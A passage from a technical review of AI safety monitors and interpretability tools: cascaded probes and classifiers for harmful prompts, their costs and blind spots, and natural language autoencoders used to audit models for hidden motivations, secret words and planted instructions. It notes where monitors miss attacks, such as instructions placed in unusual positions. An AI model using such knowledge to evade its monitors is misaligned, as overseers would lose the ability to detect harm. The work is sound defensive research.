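The two-term score depends only on the parameters of the first two terms, which stay fixed when later terms are trained. Adding terms therefore doesn't change any two-term score, and any threshold an operator has chosen for the two-term version remains valid. In Matryoshka training, the losses at longer lengths also change the early entries, so scores at shorter lengths are not guaranteed to stay the same. The one-term version is an ordinary linear probe, so making the monitor adjustable has no drawback at the shortest setting.

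Freezing the early terms may hurt performance at longer settings, because those terms can't adapt to the later ones. It also doesn't guarantee that adding another term will help. A new term that doesn't help on the training data could stay at zero, but one that does help there can still make decisions on new prompts worse.

To test the method, Oldfield and colleagues also trained the polynomial in the usual way, with a loss only on the full five-term score. Its shortened versions were unreliable, while term-by-term training gave good classifiers at every length on all four language models. TopK SAEs similarly did badly at active counts far from the one used in training. The polynomial comparison shows that the shorter versions need their own training, but it leaves open whether freezing is the best way to provide it, because it doesn't include a polynomial trained on the sum of the losses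 at all five lengths.

### A fixed setting or an early exit

An operator can use the polynomial in two ways. One is to choose the same number of terms for every prompt, perhaps one term when traffic is heavy and five when compute is available. The other is to run it as a cascade, which stops as soon as the score is clear enough:

1. Start with the offset w₀.
2. Add the next term and convert the total to a probability.
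3. If the probability is at most τ or at least 1 − τ, stop and return the decision.
4. Otherwise go back to step 2. After the last term, return the decision whatever the probability is.

With τ = 0.2, a prompt that scores 0.04 after the linear term passes as harmless. A prompt that scores 0.65 goes on to the second term, and if that term raises the probability to 0.85, the cascade stops and flags the prompt. A smaller τ requires more confidence before stopping, so more prompts go on to later terms.

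Oldfield and colleagues tested the classifier on WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to be hard to classify. The table shows F1 scores on the test prompts, averaged over five training runs. The MLP is a small neural network with about as many parameters as the full polynomial, and the bilinear probe uses only products of pairs.

| Model | Linear probe | Bilinear probe | MLP | Five-term polynomial |
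|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.2 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The gains from four extra terms are small. They range from almost nothing on Qwen to 1.4 points on gpt-oss, and on Llama the bilinear probe does better than the polynomial. On Qwen, the extra terms raised F1 by 1.9 points on prompts held out from the training set but by only 0.04 on the test set. For some kinds of harm, the gains are much larger than the average. With Gemma, the full polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about private information and on prompts involving social stereotypes.

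Choosing a better layer can matter as much as adding terms. The main comparison considered two layers per model. When Oldfield and colleagues tried six layers of Llama-3.2-3B, layer 12 gave the best validation scores for both classifiers. At that layer, the linear probe scored 84.6 on the test set and the polynomial scored 84.8, which reduces the polynomial's advantage on this model from 1.2 points to 0.2. At layer 8, the polynomial was slightly worse than the linear probe. Performance often did not rise steadily as terms were added, and it levelled off when the researchers trained up to ten terms.

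The cascade is stronger evidence for the method than the full polynomial is, because with medium to high values of τ it often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

The polynomial also shows exactly how much each pair of entries adds to the score, which an MLP does not, but this may not help a reader much. In one example, the two-term score was 18.11 and the strongest pairs contributed 0.005 each, so a short list of pairs would explain almost none of that score.

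### What a cascade costs

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the average cost of a two-stage monitor as

C = c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ is the cost of the second, and f is the share of harmless requests that go on to the second. They ignore harmful requests here because those make up a negligible share of ordinary traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives real values for two systems that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the older system, a small language model checks every conversation and passes about 10% of them to a classifier three times its size. In the newer one, a linear probe does the first check and passes on about 5.5%. The table sets the compute of the larger classifier to 1, and its middle row is a hypothetical case.

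| First check | c₁ | f | Total cost | Share spent on first check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 0.333 | 0.10 | 0.433 | 77% |
| Same model, fewer cases passed on | 0.333 | 0.01 | 0.343 | 97% |
| Linear probe | about 0 | 0.055 | 0.055 | about 0% |

Passing a tenth as many cases to the larger classifier would save only about a fifth of the older system's cost, since the small model accounts for most of it. Replacing the small model with a probe cuts the cost by a factor of about 8, matching the saving Anthropic reports. A cascade costs more than running the larger classifier on everything when f exceeds 1 − c₁/c₂, which is two thirds for the older system.

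The escalation rate f depends on the traffic as well as the monitor. If unusual requests tripled f, the probe system would use three times as much compute, while the older system would use 46% more.

With more stages, the average compute per prompt is the sum of each stage's compute multiplied by the share of prompts that reach it. Suppose 5% of prompts reach the second term of the Gemma polynomial, 2% reach the third and none go further. The average is then 5,377 + 0.05 × 344,128 + 0.02 × 344,128, or about 29,000 parameters per prompt, which is 2% of the full polynomial.

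### Cases that never get a second look

The compute formula doesn't account for mistakes. Both Anthropic systems treat a conversation that scores below the first threshold as harmless and don't run the larger classifier on it. If the first check sends 95% of harmful conversations to the second, and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. A perfect second check would raise this only to 95%.

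The polynomial cascade also can't correct mistakes that the linear term makes with high confidence, because it only evaluates more terms when the score is uncertain. A harmful prompt that scores 0.04 after the linear term stops there, even if the other four terms would have raised its score to 0.9. Similarly, a harmless prompt that the linear term flags with high confidence stays flagged.

This blind spot doesn't always show up in test scores. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a two-stage system sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone. The two classifiers made different mistakes, and the first check removed more of the stronger one's false alarms than of its correct detections. The researchers caution that this result comes from a fixed set of examples and may not hold against people trying to get past the monitor.

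An operator could estimate how much the first check misses by sending a random sample of cleared requests to the second. For the probe system, re-examining 1% of them would raise compute only from 0.055 to about 0.064. But the sample would catch very few of the missed cases. If one cleared request in 100,000 is harmful, the operator would have to re-examine an average of about 100,000 to find one.

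### Probes backed by language models

The rule for choosing which cases to escalate matters as much as the classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues rank conversations by probe score, send the ones closest to the median to a language model, and average the two scores. For a given amount of compute, the combination did better than the probe or the language model alone, even when the language model was less accurate than the probe.

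However, the median rule may not suit real traffic. Half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, so the median was probably near the boundary between the two classes. If only one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, the median conversation is plainly harmless, and the rule would send the wrong cases to the language model. An operator would have to centre the band on a much higher percentile.

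Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a probe with two thresholds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A request that scores below the lower threshold counts as harmless, one that scores above the upper threshold counts as harmful, and a language model decides the rest. When the language model decided 8% of cases, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. They also report a cascade that beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. By the cost formula, that corresponds to sending about 2% of cases to the language model, not 8%. Their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini.

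Anthropic's account gives more detail on performance with real users. The table compares four systems and gives their compute relative to the first. An attack counts as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Compute | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
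|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The probe reads activations from every layer of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and updates its score as the model writes. For escalated conversations, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, running it alongside the live service on traffic from December 2025, and found that it would have refused fewer than 1% of the conversations that the probe escalated.

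Only part of the savings comes from the cascades. The drop from 150 to 27.8 is a factor of 5.4. A more efficient version of the larger classifier accounts for a factor of 3, which leaves somewhat less than a factor of 2 for the first cascade.

The evidence that the probe system is more robust is also weak. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the older cascade. At the older cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 failures on average, so finding one could easily be luck. The results suggest that cutting compute eightfold didn't make the system much less robust. The probe system refused slightly more real requests than the older cascade.

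Probes and language models seem to work well together because they make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared a probe with two language model classifiers on about 7,000 conversations from earlier attack tests. The probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. The later terms of a polynomial are less able to correct earlier ones, because all the terms are computed from the same averaged activation. Adding terms can't recover information that averaging has removed. Oldfield and colleagues suggest that a language model could be used as a final stage after the polynomial.

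### Escalating when a probe hesitates

A diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills it in over a series of steps, so a monitor can read a new activation at each one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, use this series to find prompts that a linear probe is likely to get wrong. Their monitor has four steps:

1. A linear probe scores the activation at every step, averaged over the tokens.
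2. The monitor counts hesitations, meaning steps at which the score is within a distance τ of the boundary between safe and unsafe.
3. If the count is λ or lower, the linear probe decides by majority vote over all the steps.
4. If the count is higher, a larger probe reads the stretch from the first hesitation to the last and makes the decision.

Suppose the boundary is 0, τ is 0.5 and λ is 2. A prompt with scores of 2.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.8 has three hesitations, so the larger probe reads the middle three steps. A monitor that used only the final score, 1.8, would have treated this prompt as a clear case.

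Hesitation was a good sign of difficulty. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion model, the linear probe's F1 was about 90% on prompts without hesitation and between 55% and 77% on those with the most. The full monitor with an MLP as the larger probe scored 89.5 on WildGuardMix, compared with 87.6 for a linear probe and 87.8 for an MLP applied to every prompt. Its average parameter count implies that it escalated about a quarter of the prompts to the MLP. Across four models and two datasets, the monitor beat the best of eight alternatives by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

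Part of this gain comes from training the larger probe only on examples where the linear probe hesitated. Liu and colleagues tested this separately from escalation:

| Larger probe trained on | Applied to | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | All prompts | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| All examples | Escalated prompts | 88.5 | 88.3 |
| Hesitant examples | All prompts | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| Hesitant examples | Escalated prompts | 89.5 | 90.3 |

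On WildGuardMix, most of the improvement comes from the choice of training examples. On ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, most of it appears only with both changes. The later terms of Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial train on every example, so focusing their training on uncertain ones might help too.

The operator can change λ without retraining. Raising it from 4 to 27 changed F1 by less than 0.8 points on ToxicChat, so the monitor can use less compute with little loss. But the linear probe still misclassifies some prompts without hesitation (F1 is about 90% on these), and those mistakes never reach the larger probe.

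### Calibration at each stage

A cascade that stops at a given probability relies on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the prompts it scores at 0.9 are harmful. If only 70% of them are, a cascade with τ = 0.1 will stop too early on many harmless prompts.

Oldfield and colleagues found that their polynomial was reasonably well calibrated after every term on WildGuardMix. This supports using one value of τ throughout the cascade, at least for similar prompts. But the cascade evaluates later terms only on prompts that earlier terms left uncertain, and a classifier that is well calibrated over all prompts can still be poorly calibrated on these. McKenzie and colleagues' probe was imperfectly calibrated even before any escalation, so they used the median instead of a probability of 0.5.

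Scores can also change their meaning when the prompts change. Oldfield and colleagues applied classifiers trained on WildGuardMix to ToxicChat, where about 7% of the prompts are toxic:

| Classifier | Toxic prompts caught | False alarms on harmless prompts | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79% | 12.5% | 33% |
| Five-term polynomial | 82% | 8.0% | 44% |

The extra terms helped more here than on WildGuardMix, but most alarms were still false. Oldfield and colleagues attribute this mainly to different standards for what counts as harmful. The rarity of toxic prompts also contributes. If half the prompts were toxic, about 91% of the polynomial's alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. A monitor trained where harmful prompts are common will therefore overestimate the probability of harm where they are rare.

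Liu and colleagues couldn't reuse their hesitation threshold on new datasets, and chose τ and λ again using labelled examples from each one. On ToxicChat, F1 varied by up to 3.5 points across the settings they tried. Their monitor beat the other probes on new datasets by 2.7 to 4.3 points, so some of that lead may come from tuning on those labelled examples.

All the probes performed much worse on the new datasets. The performance of a Llama Guard model with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned on WildGuardMix, fell less. It scored 80.4 on ToxicChat, compared with 73.2 and 75.3 for two versions of D²-Monitor, although all three had scored almost the same on WildGuardMix. A language model may still work when a probe has become unreliable, which is another reason to use one for the second check, although it can only help with the cases it receives.

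Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and that getting similar results by training on long prompts took more than ten times the resources. They instead replaced the weighted average over tokens with the highest-scoring token, which stops a long text from diluting a strong signal. Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial takes an average over tokens as input, so it may have the same weakness.

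Changed inputs can affect how much compute a cascade uses as well as its accuracy. If scores move towards the boundary, more cases go to the compute-heavy check and the operator will notice the higher compute use. If the probe becomes confidently wrong instead, the escalation rate can stay the same or fall. Nobody seems to have published measurements of each stage's calibration on changed inputs, and Liu and colleagues describe calibration under such changes as an open problem.

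## Concept lists and written explanations of adjustable length

A researcher who audits a model needs output they can read, while a safety monitor can pass its score directly to a program. For readable output, the detail budget limits the number of concepts or words in an explanation, or the number of positions in a text that get an explanation.

### Classifiers that go through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts properties with human names, such as "orange bill", and then chooses a class from those predictions alone. An expert who notices a wrong property can correct it, and the classifier then updates its answer. Checking a hundred properties per image is slow, so Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a version that also works with only the first few:

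1. Before training, a program ranks the concepts. At each step it adds the concept c with the highest value of I(c; y) − (average of I(c; c′) over the concepts c′ already on the list), where y is the class and I is mutual information.
2. A network predicts every concept from the image and puts the predictions in ranked order.
3. As in Matryoshka embeddings, each prefix (the first 8 concepts, the first 16 and so on) has its own linear classifier, called a head, and its own loss. Training also includes a loss for wrong concepts.

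The subtraction in step 1 keeps near-duplicates out of the short lists. For example, "red breast" and "red chest" both help to identify a robin, but once one is on the list, adding a concept such as beak shape helps more than adding the other phrase.

The table shows accuracy on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 112 concepts.

| Concepts used | Nested model | Trained for this size |
|---|---|---|
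| 8 | 40.9% | not reported |
| 16 | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| 32 | 71.8% | not reported |
| 112 | 73.2% | 70.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the nested model matches separately trained ones, but they report results for separate models at only two sizes, and the nested model does worse at the smaller one. That gap may have little to do with nesting. When they trained the concept predictor first and the heads afterwards, accuracy with 16 concepts was 72.1%, well above both figures in the table.

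The ranking matters more here than in a Matryoshka embedding, where training decides what the early entries contain. A named concept has a fixed meaning, so training can't move other information into its place. The 8-concept head had an F1 of about 3% with the concepts in random order and 34% with them ranked. The useful length depends on the task. On LAD, a collection with 256 concepts, accuracy was 15% with 16 concepts and 95% with 128.

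Accuracy drops when the head doesn't match the concept budget. After an expert corrects the first 16 concepts on CUB, the 16-concept head is right 88.7% of the time. The full head, which mixes those 16 corrections with 96 uncorrected predictions, is right 83.0% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the number of concepts an expert has to check can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the list's length, provided the chance of needing each longer prefix falls as fast as the prefixes grow. On CUB, they fitted a fall of only about 4% per level. If that figure applied to prefixes that double in length, then by their own theorem an expert would need about K^0.95 checks for K concepts, which is almost linear. On CelebA, a collection of faces, three corrections brought accuracy close to 100%. But the published ranking for CelebA starts with "attractive", the label the model is supposed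 to predict, so the first correction may give the model the answer.

These models build interpretability into a new classifier, using images that people have already labelled with concepts. They can't show what an existing language model represents.

### Concept lists that a second model reads

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) read the internals of an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each token, an encoder much like that of a TopK SAE keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts. A decoder, an adapted copy of Llama, receives these concepts and a question such as "Is the assistant using any shortcuts to get the answer?" The encoder never receives the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many different questions.

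To train the encoder and decoder, the researchers split web text into three consecutive segments of 16 tokens. Llama reads the first two, and the decoder predicts the third from the concepts active in the second. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user. The concepts have automatically written labels, so a person can compare the decoder's answers with the active concepts. However, the limit on active concepts applies to each token, so a 100-token prompt still produces 1,600 entries.

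The researchers also changed the number of active concepts after training. They used prompts that trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions, and checked whether the decoder's answers revealed the harmful request. Raising the number from 16 to 32 helped, but 64 sometimes reduced performance. The researchers attribute the drop to inputs too unlike those in training, the same problem that TopK SAEs have above their training count. But on the most complicated attack, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate, even though raw activations are less like the training inputs still. The 16-concept list must therefore also have left out useful information. In short runs, training with a higher count brought at most small gains. Training at several counts at once solved the problem for SAEs, but nobody seems to have tried it with these decoders.

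The concept lists are less impressive than the decoder's answers. When the researchers injected a known concept into Llama's activations, the 16 best-matching entries from an ordinary SAE included more that were directly relevant than the concept list did. In another test, the decoder often gave legal liability as the reason Llama refused harmful requests. For 48 of 50 requests, one of the strongest concepts had a label mentioning legal contexts. This is weak confirmation of the decoder's answer, because the same label also covers full stops, formal contexts and references to future events, so the concept could probably fire on many harmless requests too.

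### Explanations in ordinary language

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of concepts with a short text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make one from two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation.
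2. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the explanation and produces an activation.
3. The training program updates the reconstructor to bring its output closer to the original activation.
4. It updates the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a better reconstruction.

Both models reduce the same loss:

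L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the explanation and AR(z) is the reconstruction. Nothing in this formula requires z to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, and then penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from that starting point. The NLAs explained 30–40% of the variance after this first stage and 60–80% at the end.

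NLAs have been useful in audits. In one test, an auditor had to find a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with NLAs found it 12–15% of the time without access to the training data that implanted it, compared with less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

### What happens when the text is shorter

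The original method's loss has no term for explanation length, so explanations can be any length up to a cap. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released verbalizers write 130 tokens on average, with a maximum of 150.

Much of the text in these explanations may be unnecessary for reconstruction. In informal experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small per-token penalty shortened explanations by about 40%, partly through terser wording, and lowered the variance explained by only 1.5 percentage points. With the largest penalty, the verbalizer usually just repeated the last few words of the input, which help the reconstructor but don't help an analyst who already has the input.

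Each of these penalties required a separate training run, so the experiments compare a series of fixed tools. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how cutting a finished explanation short affects reconstruction or truthfulness. It may work poorly, because published explanations often start with the general kind of text and end with the latest token and what might follow it. If the reconstructor relies heavily on that last part, as the penalized versions suggest, cutting off the end would remove some of the most useful information. A Matryoshka-style loss on the opening words might fix the order, but so far this is only a proposal. It could also push the verbalizer towards unnatural shorthand, since some activations need more words than others.

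The closest published test of length concerns descriptions of SAE latents. Zhang and Wang asked a language model for descriptions with limits of 15, 30 and 60 words, and accuracy on a strict ranking test rose only from 57.3% to 58.9% to 60.2%. The descriptions actually averaged 23, 29 and 35 words, so the test covers a much narrower range than the limits suggest. Longer descriptions also didn't help the latents that were hardest to describe catch up. One group trailed the rest by 4.5 points with the shortest limit and 4.8 with the longest.

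### Which positions to explain

An NLA writes a separate explanation for each activation, so explaining fewer positions saves more than shortening each explanation. To look for the best positions, Torrielli and colleagues first explained every one. They generated 4.7 million explanations for four models, using transcripts with hidden malicious instructions, lies or secret words. They then used a language model to judge whether each explanation was about the relevant threat.

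They then tested ways of choosing positions in advance. Some used signals from inside the model, such as its uncertainty about the next token or the size of the activation. A simpler ranker used only the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belonged to the user's message, the reply or the markers between them. The simple ranker beat the best single internal signal in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset.

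An audit succeeded if it found at least one relevant explanation. The table shows the success rate of audits that explained 5% of positions, as a share of the success rate from explaining every position.

| Transcripts | Chat structure | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection (planted instructions) | 99.5% | 76.1% |
| Tensor Trust (human-written attacks) | 100% | 100% |
| Models with a secret word | 95.8% | 59.4% |
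| Liars' Bench (lies) | 81.3% | not stated |

Median transcript lengths ranged from 74 to 264 tokens, so 5% was only about 4 to 13 explanations. On Tensor Trust, most positions gave a relevant explanation, so there was little to gain from choosing well. The other results may depend on where the threats were, because each dataset puts them in a fixed part of the conversation and the ranker learned from labelled transcripts of the same kind. An attacker who put instructions somewhere unusual might get past the ranker. The judge checked only whether an explanation was about the threat, so a false explanation could count as a success.

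Averaging the activations over a window of positions also reduces the number of explanations. A 1,024-token transcript needs 1,024 explanations if each position is explained separately, but only 16 with windows of 64 tokens. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that the best width depends on the information being sought. When a model had a secret word, the signal was clearest at the start of its reply, and averaging diluted it. When a model invented a missing fact, signs of the fabrication appeared throughout the invented passage. Wider windows made these signs easier to find, until the window extended beyond the passage.

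Bazzani and Mossing also trained one verbalizer to read windows of several widths. Three quarters of its training examples were single positions, and the rest were averages over 4, 16, 64 or 256 positions. With wide windows, it was better at finding secret words and artificially injected concepts than a verbalizer trained only on single positions. At single positions, it did about as well on most tests and better on secret words. This is the clearest case so far of adjustable resolution in written explanations, although the window width changes how much text each explanation covers, not how long the explanation is.

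### False claims and longer training

NLA explanations often include invented details. For a passage about a Korean language event at Cornell, Bazzani and Mossing's baseline NLA mentioned a Korean club at Loyola Chicago. To reduce such errors, they added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones, as judged by Claude Opus 4.8. When they applied both throughout training, the explanations became vague. The explanation for the Cornell passage now gave a safer but less informative description, an academic event in a "likely university setting".

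Applying the reward only in a final phase of 50 steps worked much better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the only clear loss was in detecting injected concepts. But the judge can check claims only against the text and its likely continuations, so it neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the model's private reasoning, which are often the most important ones for an auditor.

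More training didn't always help. Every audit measure that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved over the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the explanations became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem, and less useful for dating a passage of prose, even though reconstruction kept improving. Detection of secret words and injected concepts improved for most of training.

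A likely reason is that the verbalizer can improve reconstruction by repeating the input. When Bazzani and Mossing gave a reconstructor only the last 12 tokens of the text and no explanation, it accounted for 64% of the variance. An NLA that read activations from 12 positions accounted for about 80%, and its explanations quoted an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with about 3 for the baseline. Much of a good reconstruction score can therefore come from information the analyst already has.

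The baseline reads only layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. A version that reads layers 8 to 35 was better at finding secret words that are clearest in early layers, and about as good or better on the other tests. Adding a learned summary of earlier positions mainly helped with estimating when prose was written. Both versions still reconstruct only layer 24, so training may not reward them for describing what they find elsewhere.

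### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction is the wrong test because an explanation can pass by containing enough information to pick out the activation, whether or not it correctly describes what the activation does. For example, Fraser-Taliante and colleagues note that an explanation may name a king from the right dynasty whom the text never mentions. The wrong name could still help the reconstructor.

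Denamganaï (2026) proves a similar point in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose every explanation swaps the words "safe" and "dangerous", and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who takes the words at face value is misled. So no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth.

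Denamganaï also tested this with real conversations. A monitor had to rank a true account of a conversation above false versions that changed one or two details. Results are reported as gains, meaning the share of the gap between uninformed and perfect ranking that the evidence closes. For instance, if a monitor scores 25% with shuffled evidence, a gain of 12% means it scores 34% with the real evidence. A language model that read the NLA explanations gained 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92–100% when it read the transcript instead. The explanations were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen.

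An analyst who has the transcript doesn't need an NLA for such details, so the more important test is whether an NLA can reveal something the transcript can't settle. Denamganaï tested whether explanations reveal that a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer, and ran the model again without the hint to check whether it had. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing saw no improvement on a similar task with longer training or better NLAs, and suggested that activations may contain little information of this kind. Denamganaï's probe result suggests that, in at least some models, the activations do contain the information and the verbalizer leaves it out.

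There is good evidence that NLAs do more than elaborate on the text. Torrielli and colleagues gave identical prompts to models with different secret words, none of which appeared in the prompts. The explanations included the right word at 12–25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%, so the verbalizers must have got the word from the activations.

Anthropic accepts that explanations can be wrong, and says its researchers read them for themes and look for independent confirmation. In one case, explanations suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 represented an English-speaking user as Russian. This led researchers to faulty training data, which they could inspect directly, that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In another case, researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation of a half-finished poem and added the resulting difference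 to the model's activation. The model's rhyme changed to match about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld reply that such tests often confirm a weaker claim than the one in the explanation. Anthropic found that a belief of being tested appears more often in NLA explanations for evaluations than for real conversations, and less often when researchers make the evaluations more realistic. This shows that the activations encode some difference between the prompts, but that difference could be how artificial their style is. NLAs therefore seem more reliable as a source of hypotheses than as direct evidence of what a model believes.

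Repeated claims are also harder to find with only a few explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more likely to be true if they recur across neighbouring tokens, but checking this requires several explanations. When Torrielli and colleagues required three relevant explanations instead of one, the success rate with 5% of positions fell from 95.8% to 56.8% for models with a secret word.

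## One adjustable tool or several fixed ones

Anyone building a readout for other researchers has to choose between one tool that users can shorten and several tools trained separately at fixed sizes. An adjustable tool needs only one training run and one set of labels. It also lets users take a coarse reading first and a more detailed one later, with results that are comparable across levels of detail. A fixed tool can be optimized for its size, and its errors need measuring only once. It also stops users from picking whichever level of detail suits their hypothesis. Several of the arguments on both sides are weaker than they sound.

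### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind faced this choice with Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 language models that it released in December 2025. It trained the SAEs with a Matryoshka loss, so each one contains smaller dictionaries, but it still released a sweep. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, list these sizes for each of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters:

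| Layers | Dictionary widths | Target active counts |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| Four layers per model | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1 million | 10, 50, 150 |

The million-latent SAEs exist only for the residual stream, the main vector that passes from layer to layer. A user can therefore choose among twelve residual-stream SAEs at each of the four layers. Google DeepMind recommends a width of about 260,000 with 30 to 60 active latents for most work on a model's behaviour. It suggests that a width of 16,000 may be more practical for tracing circuits in the bigger models, because compute grows quickly with width.

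McDougall and colleagues say they used the Matryoshka loss to reduce feature absorption. They used prefixes of the finished single-layer SAEs only as starting points for SAEs that span several layers, and they don't offer the prefixes as smaller tools. Joining the prefixes produced several latents for the same concept at different layers, so whenever they chose a latent from an early layer, they ruled out its closest matches in later layers. They also found that latents that come earlier in an SAE fire more often, though not in strict order. They list whether Matryoshka SAEs solve feature splitting as an open problem.

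These SAEs use fixed firing thresholds, so their early latents work unchanged without the later ones. A user could therefore cut a 256k SAE to its first 16k latents and compare it with the released 16k SAE for the same layer, but nobody seems to have published this comparison. The prefixes may be at a disadvantage, because McDougall and colleagues also penalized latents that fire very often, and a short prefix relies on such latents.

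### What one training run saves

If the compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to its width, training all four SAEs in the sweep takes a third more compute than training the largest alone, because each width is about a quarter of the next. Nesting lengthened training by a quarter to a half in the experiments described earlier, so a nested SAE could need about as much compute as the sweep it replaces. It would also leave about 1.05 million latents to label instead of 1.39 million, a quarter fewer.

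Training separate SAEs for three active counts, by contrast, triples the compute at every width. The twelve SAEs together contain about 4.2 million latents and take about four times as much compute to train as the largest alone. Balagansky and colleagues' method of training at many counts at once added only about 1% to each training step, so most of the possible saving comes from making the active count adjustable rather than the width. One SAE could replace all twelve only if both its width and its active count were adjustable, and published methods mostly train for one or the other.

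A sweep of twelve fixed SAEs and an adjustable SAE with twelve permitted settings both need twelve evaluations. This weakens the point about measuring errors once. The adjustable SAE is harder to evaluate only if users can also choose untested settings.

Fixed sizes also have to be chosen well, and the best size depends on the design. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared latents with concepts that people had marked in images. In one set of results, BatchTopK SAEs matched the concepts best with 512 latents and got worse beyond that, while TopK SAEs generally kept improving up to 2,048.

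### Is any size the right one?

A single dictionary would be enough if it contained the model's true features and nothing else. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already had, so it has to replace its counterparts there instead of being added to them.

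Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues mostly sorted latents by how closely their directions matched. They compared two SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 and 1,536 latents. In the larger SAE, 657 latents had no close match in the smaller one. The other 879 did, but the smaller SAE has only 768 latents, so some of them must share a match.

Some latents in the larger SAEs combine several simpler concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the latent directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents, and it split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and large ones contain latents that aren't basic units. Leask and colleagues conclude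 that no width is canonical. They advise researchers to try several widths and choose by task, but they have no rule for choosing.

Re-description complicates a detail setting because a larger dictionary may replace old latents as well as add new ones. For example, "scientist" and "German" may give way to "Einstein". Nested training prevents this by keeping the early latents in every larger dictionary. This makes the levels consistent with each other, but the designer still has to choose where each level ends, and hedging makes the early latents depend on that choice.

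*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) is more optimistic. It assumes that activations are sparse sums of fixed feature directions, and proves that SAEs with a suitable number of active latents then recover the most common features first. Larger SAEs keep these and add rarer ones. The guarantee is modest, though, because if the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, a dictionary has to be four times as wide to guarantee twice as many features.

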